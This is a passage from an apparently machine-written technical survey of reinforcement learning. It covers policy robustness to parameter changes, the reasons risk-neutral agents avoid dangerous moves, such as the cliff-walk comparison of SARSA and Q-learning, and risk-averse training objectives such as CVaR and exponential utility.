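| Hopper, noisy actions | 3,217 → 1,467 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
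| Walker2D, noisy actions | 4,883 → 607 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| HalfCheetah, heavier torso | 4,837 → 3,865 | 6,562 → 6,210 |
| Hopper, heavier torso | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
| Walker2D, heavier torso | 4,957 → 782 | 5,205 → 5,284 |

On HalfCheetah, the SAM policies were much better even before the disturbance, so part of their lead may come from better training in general. Walker2D is a fairer comparison because the undisturbed averages differ by only about 5%. With the heavier torso, the ordinary policies lost 84% of their return, while the SAM policies lost none.

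Lee and Yoon also measured the curvature of the return as the policy's parameters change. SAM reduced it from about 7,240 to 272 on Walker2D, but only from 131 to 81 on Hopper. SAM still eliminated the loss from the heavier torso on both robots, so the reduction in curvature did not predict the size of the benefit. Another method, which trains the policy against an adversary that pushes the robot, was almost as robust to the heavier torso on Walker2D, where its return fell from 4,393 to 4,343. Lee and Yoon did not measure curvature for that method, so its policies may or may not tolerate parameter changes.

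The study compares training methods, and SAM may change a policy in more than one way. It also reports average returns under disturbance, so we can't tell from it how often the robots fell. All the tests were in simulation.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* provides similar but less direct evidence from a different family of algorithms. It trained policies on a sequence of tasks with changes such as shifted sensor readings, altered physics and reversed actions, and recorded their return on each new task before further training. Evolution strategies, whose policies tolerated the largest parameter changes, had the highest return on the new task in 10 of 14 settings. But evolution strategies differ from PPO in many other ways, and in Flageat and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, their policies were often unsteady from episode to episode.

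#### Sensitivity of the gait or of the network

A policy's sensitivity to parameter changes also depends on how its network encodes the gait. The networks in Rahn and colleagues' study used *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. If an engineer multiplies every weight and bias feeding a layer of such units by ten and divides the weights leaving it by ten, the robot moves exactly as before. But a fixed-size change to one of the outgoing weights now has ten times the effect. The rescaled policy would therefore look more fragile under fixed-size random changes, even though both policies would respond identically to a push or a slippery floor. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* avoids this problem by scaling each random change to the size of the layer's weights.

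Training updates are not random, so the direction of a change might matter as well as its size. In the same study, PPO policies were as fragile along PPO's own updates as in random directions. Policies from ReDo-PPO, a variant that restarts inactive units, tolerated changes about twice as large along their own updates.

Rahn and colleagues collected some evidence on whether a policy's fragility comes from its gait or its network. They trained new networks to imitate TD3 policies (*behaviour cloning*) and measured the copies' post-update returns. If fragility came entirely from the gait, a good copy of a fragile policy should be about as fragile as the original. On HalfCheetah, the left-tail probabilities of originals and copies had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.76 on Ant, 0.45 on Hopper and only 0.22 on Walker2D, although the average returns of originals and copies on Walker2D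 had a correlation of 0.97.

This fits the HalfCheetah videos, in which one gait stays close to the ground and the other tips into the air. On Walker2D, much of the fragility seems to depend on something other than the average quality of the gait. But the copies may have walked slightly differently, and the researchers altered them with updates from the imitation objective instead of TD3's, so the low correlation could have more than one explanation. On average, the copies were about as fragile as the originals.

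A direct test would take pairs of policies like those in the videos, with equal average returns but different post-update spreads, freeze their parameters, and expose them to the same pushes, loads and floor conditions. If the policies with wider spreads fell more often, an engineer could use the post-update distribution to screen policies before deployment. Neither Rahn and colleagues nor Lee and Yoon ran this comparison.

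This inference is unnecessary when the robot will keep learning in use. Each training step is then the same kind of parameter change that Rahn and colleagues studied, so an engineer can use the post-update distribution to estimate the chance that the next step will make the robot fall. The engineer could reduce that risk by testing each updated policy in simulation before installing it, which takes one or a few runs per update instead of the thousands needed to map the policy's neighbourhood.

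## Why a policy avoids a high-reward move that sometimes ends in disaster

Both of Rahn and colleagues' cheetah policies were trained with TD3, which maximises expected return. The steadier cheetah runs with its body close to the ground, so its policy may look risk-averse, but it was not trained to give up mean return to avoid bad outcomes.

Avoiding a dangerous move is weak evidence of risk aversion, because a risk-neutral agent, which is trained only to maximize mean return, may avoid the same move for at least four reasons. The move may lower the mean return. The agent's random actions during training may make the move more dangerous than it would be after training. Early failures may have made the move rare before the agent learned to do it well. Or the critic may predict too low a return for it.

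### The break-even failure rate

Suppose an agent expects to collect $V$ more points in an episode if it carries on as usual. It could first attempt a move that adds $g$ points if it succeeds. If the move fails, which happens with probability $p$, the agent forfeits the remaining $V$ points and pays a further cost $C$. The attempt raises the mean return when

$$(1-p)(g+V) - pC > V, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{g}{g+V+C}.$$

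With $g=10$, $V=200$ and $C=0$, the break-even failure rate is $10/210$, or 4.8%. A risk-neutral agent should therefore avoid a move that fails 5% of the time, even though the scoring rule has no penalty for failing, because the agent loses 200 points when the episode ends. Walker2D's scoring rule also has no penalty for failing.

The break-even rate also depends on how much of the episode remains. Suppose a walker earns 4 points a step and could gain 100 extra points by lunging forward. At step 200 of 1,000 it has 3,200 points left to earn, so the lunge is worthwhile only if it fails less than 3% of the time. At step 900 it has 400 points left, and the limit rises to 20%. An agent that could observe the time would look timid early on and reckless near the end, even though its attitude to risk stayed the same.

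Discounting can make an agent take more risks. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless stream of 4 points a step is worth only 400 points, so the lunge is worthwhile up to a failure rate of about 20%, even at step 200. Training therefore favours a lunge that fails 10% of the time, because $0.9 \times 500 = 450$ is more than 400. An evaluator who adds up the undiscounted rewards would find that the same lunge lowers the mean return from 3,200 to 2,970. The policy looks reckless to the evaluator only because training gave later rewards less weight.

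The formula also predicts when a risk-neutral agent will gamble. *Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) describes a small grid in which some moves on the direct route earned 100 points with probability 0.6 and lost 100 with probability 0.4. Each of these moves had a mean of 20 points and a standard deviation of 98. All other moves lost 1 point, except those into the goal, which earned 150. Losing 100 points did not end the episode, so $V$ drops out of the formula and the break-even failure rate is $100/(100+100) = 50\%$, above the actual rate of 40%. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the expected return of each action, took the direct route rather than a slightly longer one that avoided the risky moves.

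### The agent's own random actions

An agent has to try actions it does not currently prefer in order to discover better ones. Under the common *$\varepsilon$-greedy* rule, the agent picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. These random actions can make a move dangerous during training even if it would be safe afterwards.

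The usual demonstration is the *cliff walk*, a textbook grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode. The agent always moves in the direction it picks, so the only source of chance is the randomness in its choice of actions.

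The shortest route takes 13 steps: one up, eleven to the right along the edge of the cliff, and one down. If $\varepsilon$ is 10% and there are four directions, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping down at random from each of the ten squares above the cliff. It also has a 2.5% chance of stepping right into the cliff from the start. With one visit to each square, the chance of at least one fall is

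$$1 - 0.975^{11} \approx 24\%.$$

A detour along the top row takes 17 steps and passes the cliff only at the start. The path along the edge scores 4 points more if the agent doesn't fall, but each fall loses 100 points and wastes about six steps. The episode continues after a fall, so the agent does not lose $V$, and the break-even fall rate is about $4/110$, or 3.6%. Crossing the ten squares above the cliff adds a fall risk of about 22%. For an agent that will keep acting randomly, the mean return is roughly −50 along the edge and −20 along the top, allowing for repeated falls and random wandering, so the detour is better if the goal is the highest mean.

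#### What SARSA and Q-learning estimate

Two algorithms reach different answers on this grid because they evaluate different behaviour. Both store an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, Q-learning makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right],$$

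where $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor (1 in this task). The maximum means that Q-learning evaluates each action as if the agent will choose the best action every time from then on.

SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, replaces the maximum with the value of the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

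On a square above the cliff, the next action is a random step down about once in 40 visits. Each of these steps loses at least 100 points, so SARSA's estimate of the value of entering the square falls by about 2.5 points. Over ten squares, the estimate falls by 25 points, far more than the 4 points saved by taking the edge route, so SARSA learns the detour. After a fall, Q-learning lowers its estimate for the step down but not for the square, so it learns the edge route and keeps falling off during training.

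The published returns agree with this calculation. *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* (van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues, 2009) compared SARSA and Q-learning on the cliff walk with 10% random actions, along with Expected Sarsa, a variant that averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one taken. Over 100,000 episodes, Expected Sarsa had a higher average return than Q-learning at every step size. Ordinary SARSA came close to Expected Sarsa only at the smallest step size, 0.1. At large step sizes, SARSA's estimates diverged, and its average return was worse over 100,000 episodes than over the first 100. SARSA's detour therefore depends on stable learning as well as on what the algorithm estimates.

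Van Seijen and colleagues explain that Q-learning's early policies also took detours further from the cliff, and that its route moved closer to the edge as learning continued. Someone who examined only an early policy could mistake unfinished learning for caution.

#### The detour without the noise

*Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* concludes from results like these that SARSA is "a conservative algorithm". That describes the route fairly, but SARSA is still maximising the mean return of the policy it follows, including its random steps. If an evaluator switches off the random actions, neither policy ever falls, and SARSA's detour is simply slower, returning −17 in every episode compared with −13 for the path along the edge.

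*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) notes that researchers often train Q-learning agents with random actions and then test them without any, or reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0 during training. In its version of the cliff walk, with 30% random actions, SARSA kept what the paper calls a safe distance from the cliff. In a different small grid, from UBC lecture notes (2021), SARSA with 20% random actions avoided a square worth −100. The notes describe the resulting policy as safer but not optimal.

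Whether SARSA prefers the detour depends on the noise in its policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that SARSA learns the value of the noisy policy if the noise stays constant, but converges to the optimal values if the noise fades to zero and the agent still tries every action infinitely often. On the cliff walk, the edge path has a higher expected return than even a detour one row higher when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.7%, because the expected loss from falls is then less than the 2 points saved by the shorter route.

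*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) provides experimental support by comparing Q-learning with several variants on the same task. When the rate of random actions, $\varepsilon$, stayed at 10%, some variants earned more than Q-learning in the long run. When it declined with experience, the differences almost disappeared.

Even on this one grid, a detour can have causes other than action noise. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) tested G-learning, an algorithm that evaluates a softer, less committed policy early in training. That policy favoured routes far from the edge, so G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected Sarsa, without evaluating the agent's exploratory behaviour. G-learning also reached the correct values faster than either of the algorithms it was compared with.

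Walking robots probably face the same effect. PPO and SAC train stochastic policies, so a robot using a fast gait with little room for error may fall often during training but rarely in a noise-free test. The algorithm would then discard a gait that would have worked well in use. Evolution strategies average over random changes to the parameters instead of the actions, and Flageat and colleagues use the same logic to explain why these methods are steady on the Ant.

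### Early failures that prevent practice

A move can also be worth making for an expert but not for a beginner. Suppose again that success earns 10 points and failure loses 200. A beginner who fails half the time loses an average of 95 points per attempt, since $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 200 = -95$. An expert who fails 2% of the time gains an average of 5.8. A learning algorithm that correctly estimates the beginner's losses will make the move less likely, which gives the agent fewer chances to practise. The agent can then learn to avoid a move that would have earned points on average once it had improved.

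Random exploration may not be enough for the agent to learn the move. If the move requires ten specific actions in a row, none of them currently preferred, an $\varepsilon$-greedy agent with four actions and $\varepsilon = 10\%$ completes the sequence with probability $0.025^{10}$, or about one in $10^{16}$. An agent can get stuck in a similar way even when nothing is dangerous. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes an agent that settles for a nearby low-reward goal because it explores too little to find a high-reward one.

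#### The agent that stopped moving

The most relevant experiment took place in a grid with hidden lava. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, rewarded an agent with 10 points for reaching a goal and penalised it 1,000 points for stepping into lava, which also ended the episode. About 94% of episodes contained no lava at all. In the others, the agent could not see the lava directly. It received a code that identified the layout, so it had to learn from experience which squares to avoid under each code. (The rarest layouts shared a single code.)

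PPO is risk-neutral, yet in most of the five runs it converged to a policy that did not move. In some runs it learned an optimal policy. Two versions of WCSAC, a risk-averse variant of SAC, also almost never moved, although one used a setting that usually produces bolder policies. An agent's failure to move therefore does not show whether its algorithm is risk-averse.

The size of the lava penalty explains why standing still can be sensible at first. An agent that ignored the codes and walked to the goal would meet lava in up to 6% of episodes, losing up to 60 points per episode on average, while reaching the goal earns only 10. The agent also received a reward at each step based on its distance from the goal. This was presumably a penalty, since Shperberg and colleagues report negative returns for agents that hardly moved. If it was close to 1 point a step, standing still would score higher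 than ignoring the codes in episodes of fewer than about 50 steps.

But standing still was not the best policy for an agent that had learned the common layouts, because some PPO runs did better under the same rewards. The difference between runs therefore probably arose during learning. Shperberg and colleagues conjecture that PPO repeated the same damaging mistakes and learned to avoid moving altogether. They did not test this, for example by giving a motionless agent practice on the difficult layouts.

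Their own algorithm, ShieldPPO, gives the conjecture some support. It records each fatal combination of situation and action, and prevents the agent from choosing that combination again. With the same rewards, ShieldPPO quickly learned the optimal policy. When ten agents shared one record, so that each avoided the others' fatal mistakes, they learned about ten times faster than agents with separate records. In a harder version with three possible goals and a 0.5% chance of lava on every square, ShieldPPO reached the optimal policy after 30,000 steps on average, while the agents trained with all the other algorithms stopped moving.

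This evidence is not conclusive, because ShieldPPO both reduces early failures and makes moving safer for the rest of training by protecting the agent from known lava. The method also assumes that the agent learns immediately which action caused a catastrophe. When a walking robot falls, the misstep that caused the fall may have come many steps earlier.

### Critics that predict too low a return

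A critic's errors can make a good move look bad, but the more familiar error in Q-learning is overestimation. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, for the same reason that the best test average among identical policies is. Repeated updates pass this overestimate on to earlier states. Newer algorithms therefore often use a deliberately pessimistic critic.

TD3 and SAC, for example, train two critics and use the lower of their two predictions. If the predictions are independent and normally distributed around the true value $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of the lower one is

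$$\mathbb{E}[\min(Q_1,Q_2)] = \mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \mu - 0.56\,\sigma.$$

Using the lower of two critics' predictions reduces the value estimate most where the predictions are most uncertain. Suppose a familiar action has a true value of 200 and a prediction error of 2, while a rarely tried action has a true value of 205 and an error of 20. The lower prediction averages 198.9 for the familiar action and 193.7 for the rarely tried one, so the agent will tend to choose the familiar action, although its mean return is lower. The effect is weaker if the two critics make similar errors, which is likely when they learn from the same data.

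*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) offers direct but limited evidence that a pessimistic critic can produce a detour. Mainly to prevent overestimation, the method lowers the critic's predictions according to how uncertain the return is one step ahead, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the reduction. The critic learns from targets that include this reduction, so its predictions also include the reductions from later steps. If each of ten steps through a dangerous area has a reduction of half a point, the critic's estimate for entering the area falls by about 5 points.

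In the experiment, a point moves across a plane to a target, with a circular danger zone in the way. The experimenters designed the reward so that the straight route through the zone had the highest mean. As $\beta$ increased, the policy became more risk-averse and went around the zone. They ran only one seed for each value of $\beta$ and offered the result as a qualitative illustration, so it shows the effect can occur but not how reliably.

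Underestimation makes an agent avoid a risky action only if the critic underestimates that action more than the safe one. If a critic subtracts 50 points from its estimate for every action, the ranking of the actions stays the same, and so does the policy. On the cliff walk, *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* found that Double Q-learning, which uses two sets of estimates to counter overestimation, severely underestimated the values. It still earned almost the same return as the other algorithms when random actions became rare. TD3 and SAC ranked relatively poorly on reliability across rollouts in Chan and colleagues' experiment, despite their pessimistic critics.

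Biased training data can have exactly this effect. Szlak and Shamir trained Q-learning with a replay buffer and drew from it selectively. In their method, half the updates come from stored steps. The method favours actions whose rewards have varied widely, and for those actions it mostly replays the worst rewards. Consider the limiting case in which one volatile action accounts for nearly all the variation. In the grid with rewards of 100 and −100, the action's apparent mean would fall from 20 to

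$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -40.$$

The resulting policy took the longer, safer route. Szlak and Shamir did this on purpose, but an engineer could cause the same behavior by accident, for example by replaying crashes more often so that the agent learns from them faster. The objective is still the mean return, but the data no longer reflect how often each outcome occurs.

### When the agent really is risk-averse

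A deliberately risk-averse agent refuses a move even when it accurately estimates that the move has a higher mean return, because its objective includes something besides the mean, such as the CVaR of the returns. In the earlier example, the expert's move gains 5.8 points on average but ends the episode 2% of the time. A risk-neutral expert would make the move, but one that maximised the average return of its worst 10% of episodes would not. If it made the move, the worst 10 of every 100 episodes would include 2 that return 0 and 8 that return 210, for an average of 168, compared with 200 if it never attempted the move.

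This definition separates risk aversion from a low break-even rate, action noise and lack of practice, but less clearly from a pessimistic critic. A critic that is pessimistic because it has seen little data should become less so as data accumulate. But if a critic subtracts points for variable outcomes however much data it has seen, its agent may behave exactly like one with a risk-averse objective. In *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, a penalty of this kind was meant to correct the critic but also produced risk-averse behaviour.

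A risk-averse algorithm doesn't always produce careful behaviour. Szlak and Shamir tested an older method that gives more weight to outcomes worse than the critic expected and less to better ones. They used a second cliff grid, where each action had a 10% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. The reward was −12 for falling, 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other step. They tried settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 500,000 episodes, and none produced a safe route. The agent either walked along the edge, as it did with Q-learning, or jumped off the cliff immediately.

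Jumping off the cliff is consistent with extreme pessimism. An agent that expects to fall whatever it does loses another point with each step towards the goal, so its least bad plan is to fall at once. The same method found the safe route in the grid with rewards of 100 and −100. A second risk-averse method, which plans for the worst possible sequence of states, was safe on the cliff but took the volatile route in the other grid. Only the rewards were random there, and the method ignored that kind of risk.

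### Why penalised agents still cause catastrophes

An agent that causes a catastrophe did not necessarily have a reason to risk one. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games and defined one event in each game as a catastrophe. These events were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

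In the main condition, a human watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action. A neural network trained to imitate the human then took over the blocking. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked attempt. In a comparison condition, a human blocked the agent at first, but afterwards the agent was free to act and received only the penalty.

In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest total return the agents achieved in an episode. This makes $C$ greater than $g + V$ in the break-even formula, so an action that is certain to cause the catastrophe can never raise the mean. The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, which had more than ten thousand in each game. But the penalised agents' catastrophe rate did not seem to be approaching zero in any game.

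The agent might have chosen the catastrophic action at random, since its policy was stochastic, or further learning might have eroded what it had learned about the danger. To distinguish between these explanations, Saunders and colleagues counted how many catastrophes a blocked Pong agent attempted per episode, with random action choice on or off and with learning on or off.

| Action choice | Learning continues | Learning stopped |
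|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Deterministic | 0.079 | 0 |

Stopping the learning reduced the rate with or without random choices. Removing the random choices reduced the rate only when learning had stopped, and raised it more than sixfold when learning continued. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the main problem was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns from new data. An agent that avoids the danger stops collecting examples of it, so later updates can undo what it learned. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The zero in the table comes from a finite test, so it doesn't rule out rare attempts.

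The Space Invaders agent had a different problem. Its training algorithm converted every reward to +1 or −1, a common technique called *reward clipping*, so no single penalty could outweigh the points from an episode. Clipping can greatly change the break-even failure rate. If success earns 10 points, failure loses 1,000 and there is nothing else left to earn, the agent should accept a failure rate of at most 1%. Clipping these rewards to +1 and −1 raises that limit to 50%.

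In Road Runner, ordinary agents deliberately died at a moment that let them repeat part of the first level, where they scored more points than they could on the second. The catastrophe therefore raised the mean return of an agent that played the second level badly. The blocking network stopped the agent from doing this in the usual way, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right corner and waited there for its pursuer, where the network presumably failed to recognise the danger. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the network's training labels and retrained it, the death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

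### Tests that separate the causes

An engineer can find out why a policy avoids a move by changing one condition at a time. The simplest test is to force the agent to make the move, let it continue as usual, and compare the mean return with that of episodes from the same state without the move. The engineer should also compare the measured return with the critic's prediction. If the move raises the mean return but the critic predicts a decrease, the critic's error explains why the policy avoids the move.

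A forced test needs many episodes because the average gain is small and failures are rare but lose many points. If success earns 10 points, failure forfeits 200 and 2% of attempts fail, the average gain is 5.8 points, and it takes about 100 episodes for that gain to be twice its standard error. At a failure rate of 4%, just below break-even, the average gain is only 1.6 points, and reaching the same ratio takes about 2,600 episodes. A handful of forced attempts will probably all succeed, so a test that short would make almost any rare danger look worth the risk.

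To test whether action noise causes the avoidance, the engineer has to reduce the random actions gradually and keep training. Turning them off for a frozen policy is not enough, because a SARSA agent that has learned the detour will still take it. Training without them from the start would stop the agent from exploring.

Changing the penalty for failure shows whether the agent's avoidance depends on it. In the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Cliff Walking Problem*, removing the cliff's penalty made the agent take the shortest route, along the edge. A larger reward at the goal did not change the agent's behaviour, though that version also changed the step reward and the discount rate. When failure ends the episode, removing the penalty may have no effect, because the agent still loses $V$ by failing.

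If the agent may never have practised the move, the engineer can start episodes partway through a successful attempt, then shift the starting point back towards the beginning. Once the agent performs the whole move reliably, the engineer resumes ordinary training. If the agent keeps using the move and earns a higher mean return, it probably avoided the move before because it lacked practice. If it stops using the move, one of the other causes is more likely.

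Several causes can act together. In the lava grid, for example, a huge penalty made the agent especially likely to avoid the risky move after early mistakes. The table shows the expected result when each cause acts alone.

| Cause of avoidance | Force the move and measure the return | Fade out action noise and keep training | Retrain with a smaller penalty | Continue training from states where the move succeeds |
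|---|---|---|---|---|
| The move lowers the mean | Mean falls | Agent still avoids the move | Agent takes it once the failure rate is below $g/(g+V+C)$ | Agent drops it again |
| Random actions in training | Mean falls with the noise on and rises with it off | Agent takes the move | Agent takes it at a penalty that depends on the noise | Agent drops it again while the noise remains |
| Early failures | Mean falls at first and rises after practice | Agent still avoids the move | Agent may learn it and keep it when the full penalty returns | Agent learns the move and keeps it |
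| Critic predicts too low a return | Mean rises above the critic's prediction | Agent usually still avoids the move | Agent takes it only at a lower penalty than the formula gives | Agent may keep it if the new data correct the critic |
| Deliberate risk aversion | Mean rises but the worst returns get lower | Agent still avoids the move if other randomness makes it risky | Agent takes it only at a lower penalty than the formula gives | Agent drops it again |

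## Training a policy to avoid its worst outcomes

An engineer who wants a policy to avoid a dangerous move that raises the mean return has to change what training maximises. Common alternatives are the mean minus a penalty on variance, an exponential utility, and CVaR. All three can give severe failures more weight than the mean does, but they rank policies differently, and each can favour a policy that almost nobody would want.

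### Three replacements for the mean

The *mean-variance* objective subtracts a weighted variance from the mean:

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R).$$

A larger weight $\lambda$ favours policies whose returns stay close to their mean. The right weight depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the mean return by 10 and the variance by 100, so $\lambda$ must be ten times smaller to leave the choice of policy unchanged.

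Like the lower confidence bound with a standard deviation, this objective penalises unusually high returns. At a weight of 0.03, policy C (80 in 90% of episodes and 130 in the rest) gets $85 - 0.03 \times 225 = 78.25$, while a policy that always scores 80 gets 80. Training would lead to the constant policy, even though C never scores lower and sometimes scores 50 points more.

Luo (2024) proposes replacing the variance with the *Gini deviation* in *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk*. The Gini deviation is half the average distance between the returns of two independent episodes, which is 4.5 for C. With a weight of 1, the mean minus the Gini deviation equals the average of the lower of two independent returns, so it cannot be less than the worst return. C then has a value of 80.5 and beats the constant policy.

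*Exponential utility* gives low returns exponentially more influence:

$$U_\beta(\pi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta R}\right].$$

The result is the guaranteed return that scores the same under the objective as the uncertain one. When $\beta$ is small, it is close to the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the worst possible return. The objective always ranks C above the constant policy, because a higher return always has higher utility.

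A value of $\beta$ that seems moderate for small risks can be extreme for large ones. With $\beta = 0.2$, an even chance of 90 or 100 points is worth 92.8, only 2.2 less than its mean. But a robot that makes breakfast every day and scores 100, except on one day in 10,000 when it burns the food and scores 0, is worth only 46. Training would favor a robot that scores 50 every day, which halves the usual score to prevent about one failure every 27 years.

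The CVaR objective maximises the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$J_\alpha(\pi) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R).$$

CVaR equals the mean at $\alpha = 1$ and becomes more risk-averse as $\alpha$ falls. It favours policies whose bad episodes are mild, even if their good episodes are ordinary. Suppose one policy always scores 81, and another scores 80 in 10% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 90%. The 10% CVaR is 81 for the first and 80 for the second, so training would favour the first policy, even though it scores 919 points less in 90% of episodes and only one point more in the rest.

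| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Always 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | 85 | 85 | 80 |
| Mean minus 0.03 × variance | 46.75 | 84 | 78.25 | 80 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = 0.05$ | 37.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 | 80 |
| CVaR at 10% | 0 | 76 | 80 | 80 |

All three risk-averse objectives rank A last, but they order the other policies differently. CVaR ranks B below the constant policy because some of B's breakfasts score only 75.

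### Predicting the spread of future returns

An ordinary critic predicts only the average future return, so it can't distinguish A from B. A distributional critic, like the one Jabs and colleagues used for their penalties on skewness and kurtosis, predicts quantiles of the return instead. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) used 200 quantiles per action, at evenly spaced probabilities.

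The critic learns each quantile from a lopsided error. If $u$ is the observed target minus the prediction, the loss for the quantile at probability $\tau$ is

$$\ell_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\,u & \text{if } u \ge 0,\\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u < 0.\end{cases}$$

For the 10% quantile, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. It is smallest when 10% of the targets lie below the prediction, which is what a 10% quantile means. The agent computes these targets before the episode ends by adding the reward it has just received to the quantiles that the critic predicts for the next state.

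A critic with 20 quantiles could represent policy A as three zeros and seventeen values of 100, and policy B as values from 75.5 to 94.5 in steps of 1. Both sets average 85. An agent that chooses by the 10% CVaR averages only the lowest two values, which gives 0 for A and 76 for B, and picks B because its result is higher.

A walking robot can apply infinitely many possible torques, so it can't compare every action this way. In *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026), a second network proposes actions, and training adjusts that network to raise the average of the critic's lowest quantiles.

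The lower tail of the critic's return distribution is still only a prediction. The lowest of 200 evenly spaced quantiles is at the 0.25% level, so even a perfectly trained critic with these quantiles would not show a failure that happens 0.1% of the time.

### Risk at each step and risk over the episode

Choosing each action by the lower tail of its return distribution does not generally maximise the CVaR of the whole episode's return. Suppose a robot must make two deliveries. For each, a shortcut earns 50 points with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, while the main road always earns 20. The two shortcuts fail independently.

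If the robot takes both shortcuts, it earns 100 in 81% of episodes, 50 in 18% and 0 in 1%. The worst tenth of episodes contains one that earns 0 for every nine that earn 50, so the 10% CVaR is 45. Taking the main road twice earns 40 every time. An agent that maximises the CVaR of the whole episode's return therefore takes both shortcuts.

An agent that applies CVaR afresh at each step reaches the opposite conclusion. The worst tenth of outcomes for the second shortcut all earn 0, so the agent rates it at 0 and prefers the main road. The same comparison applies to the first delivery. Taking both shortcuts gets a rating of

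$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}\big(r_1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(r_2)\big) = 0,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the points from the two deliveries. This rating considers only the case in which both shortcuts fail, which happens in 1% of episodes. Over ten such deliveries, the same calculation would consider only one episode in ten billion.

Switching from one method to the other partway through an episode can be worse than using either throughout. Suppose the robot plans to take both shortcuts and the first one fails. These episodes are exactly the worst tenth, so the whole-episode CVaR is their average return. The second shortcut averages 45 and the main road earns 20, so the robot should take the shortcut. If it instead calculates a new 10% CVaR for the remaining delivery, it takes the main road and finishes with 20. The whole-episode CVaR is then 20, half of what the robot would have earned by taking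 the main road both times. A critic trained on the robot's actual later choices would account for the switch, and the robot would take the main road both times. This avoids the CVaR of 20, but the 40 it earns is still less than the 45 it could get by taking both shortcuts.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, call this problem *time inconsistency*. They use step-by-step risk because it lets an algorithm work backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. They show that optimising this risk is equivalent to maximising the mean return against an adversary that makes bad outcomes more likely at every step.

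*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) instead uses an adversary to optimise the whole-episode CVaR. The adversary has a single budget of $1/\alpha$ for the episode. After each outcome, its remaining budget is divided by the factor by which it multiplied that outcome's probability. In the delivery example, the adversary can use its whole budget of 10 to raise the first shortcut's chance of failure from 10% to 100%. The second shortcut still averages 45 points, so the whole-episode rating of taking both shortcuts is 45. If the adversary received a new budget of 10 for each delivery, it could make both fail, which gives the step-by-step rating of 0.

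The best choice for the whole-episode CVaR can depend on what has already happened, as it does after the first shortcut fails. Godbout and colleagues consider only policies that ignore this history and acknowledge that these policies can be suboptimal. Exponential utility avoids the problem when returns are undiscounted. Since $e^{-\beta(r_1+r_2)} = e^{-\beta r_1}e^{-\beta r_2}$, the points already collected multiply the expectation for every remaining option by the same factor, so they don't change the options' order.

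### Why learning from the worst episodes is slow

Algorithms that maximise CVaR directly often estimate how a small change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ would affect it. For continuous returns, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[(R-q_\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\text{episode}) \,\middle|\, R\le q_\alpha\right],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return and $p_\theta$ is the probability of the episode under the current policy. An update makes the worst episodes less likely, in proportion to how far they fall below the quantile. At $\alpha = 10\%$, 900 of every 1,000 episodes serve only to locate the quantile.

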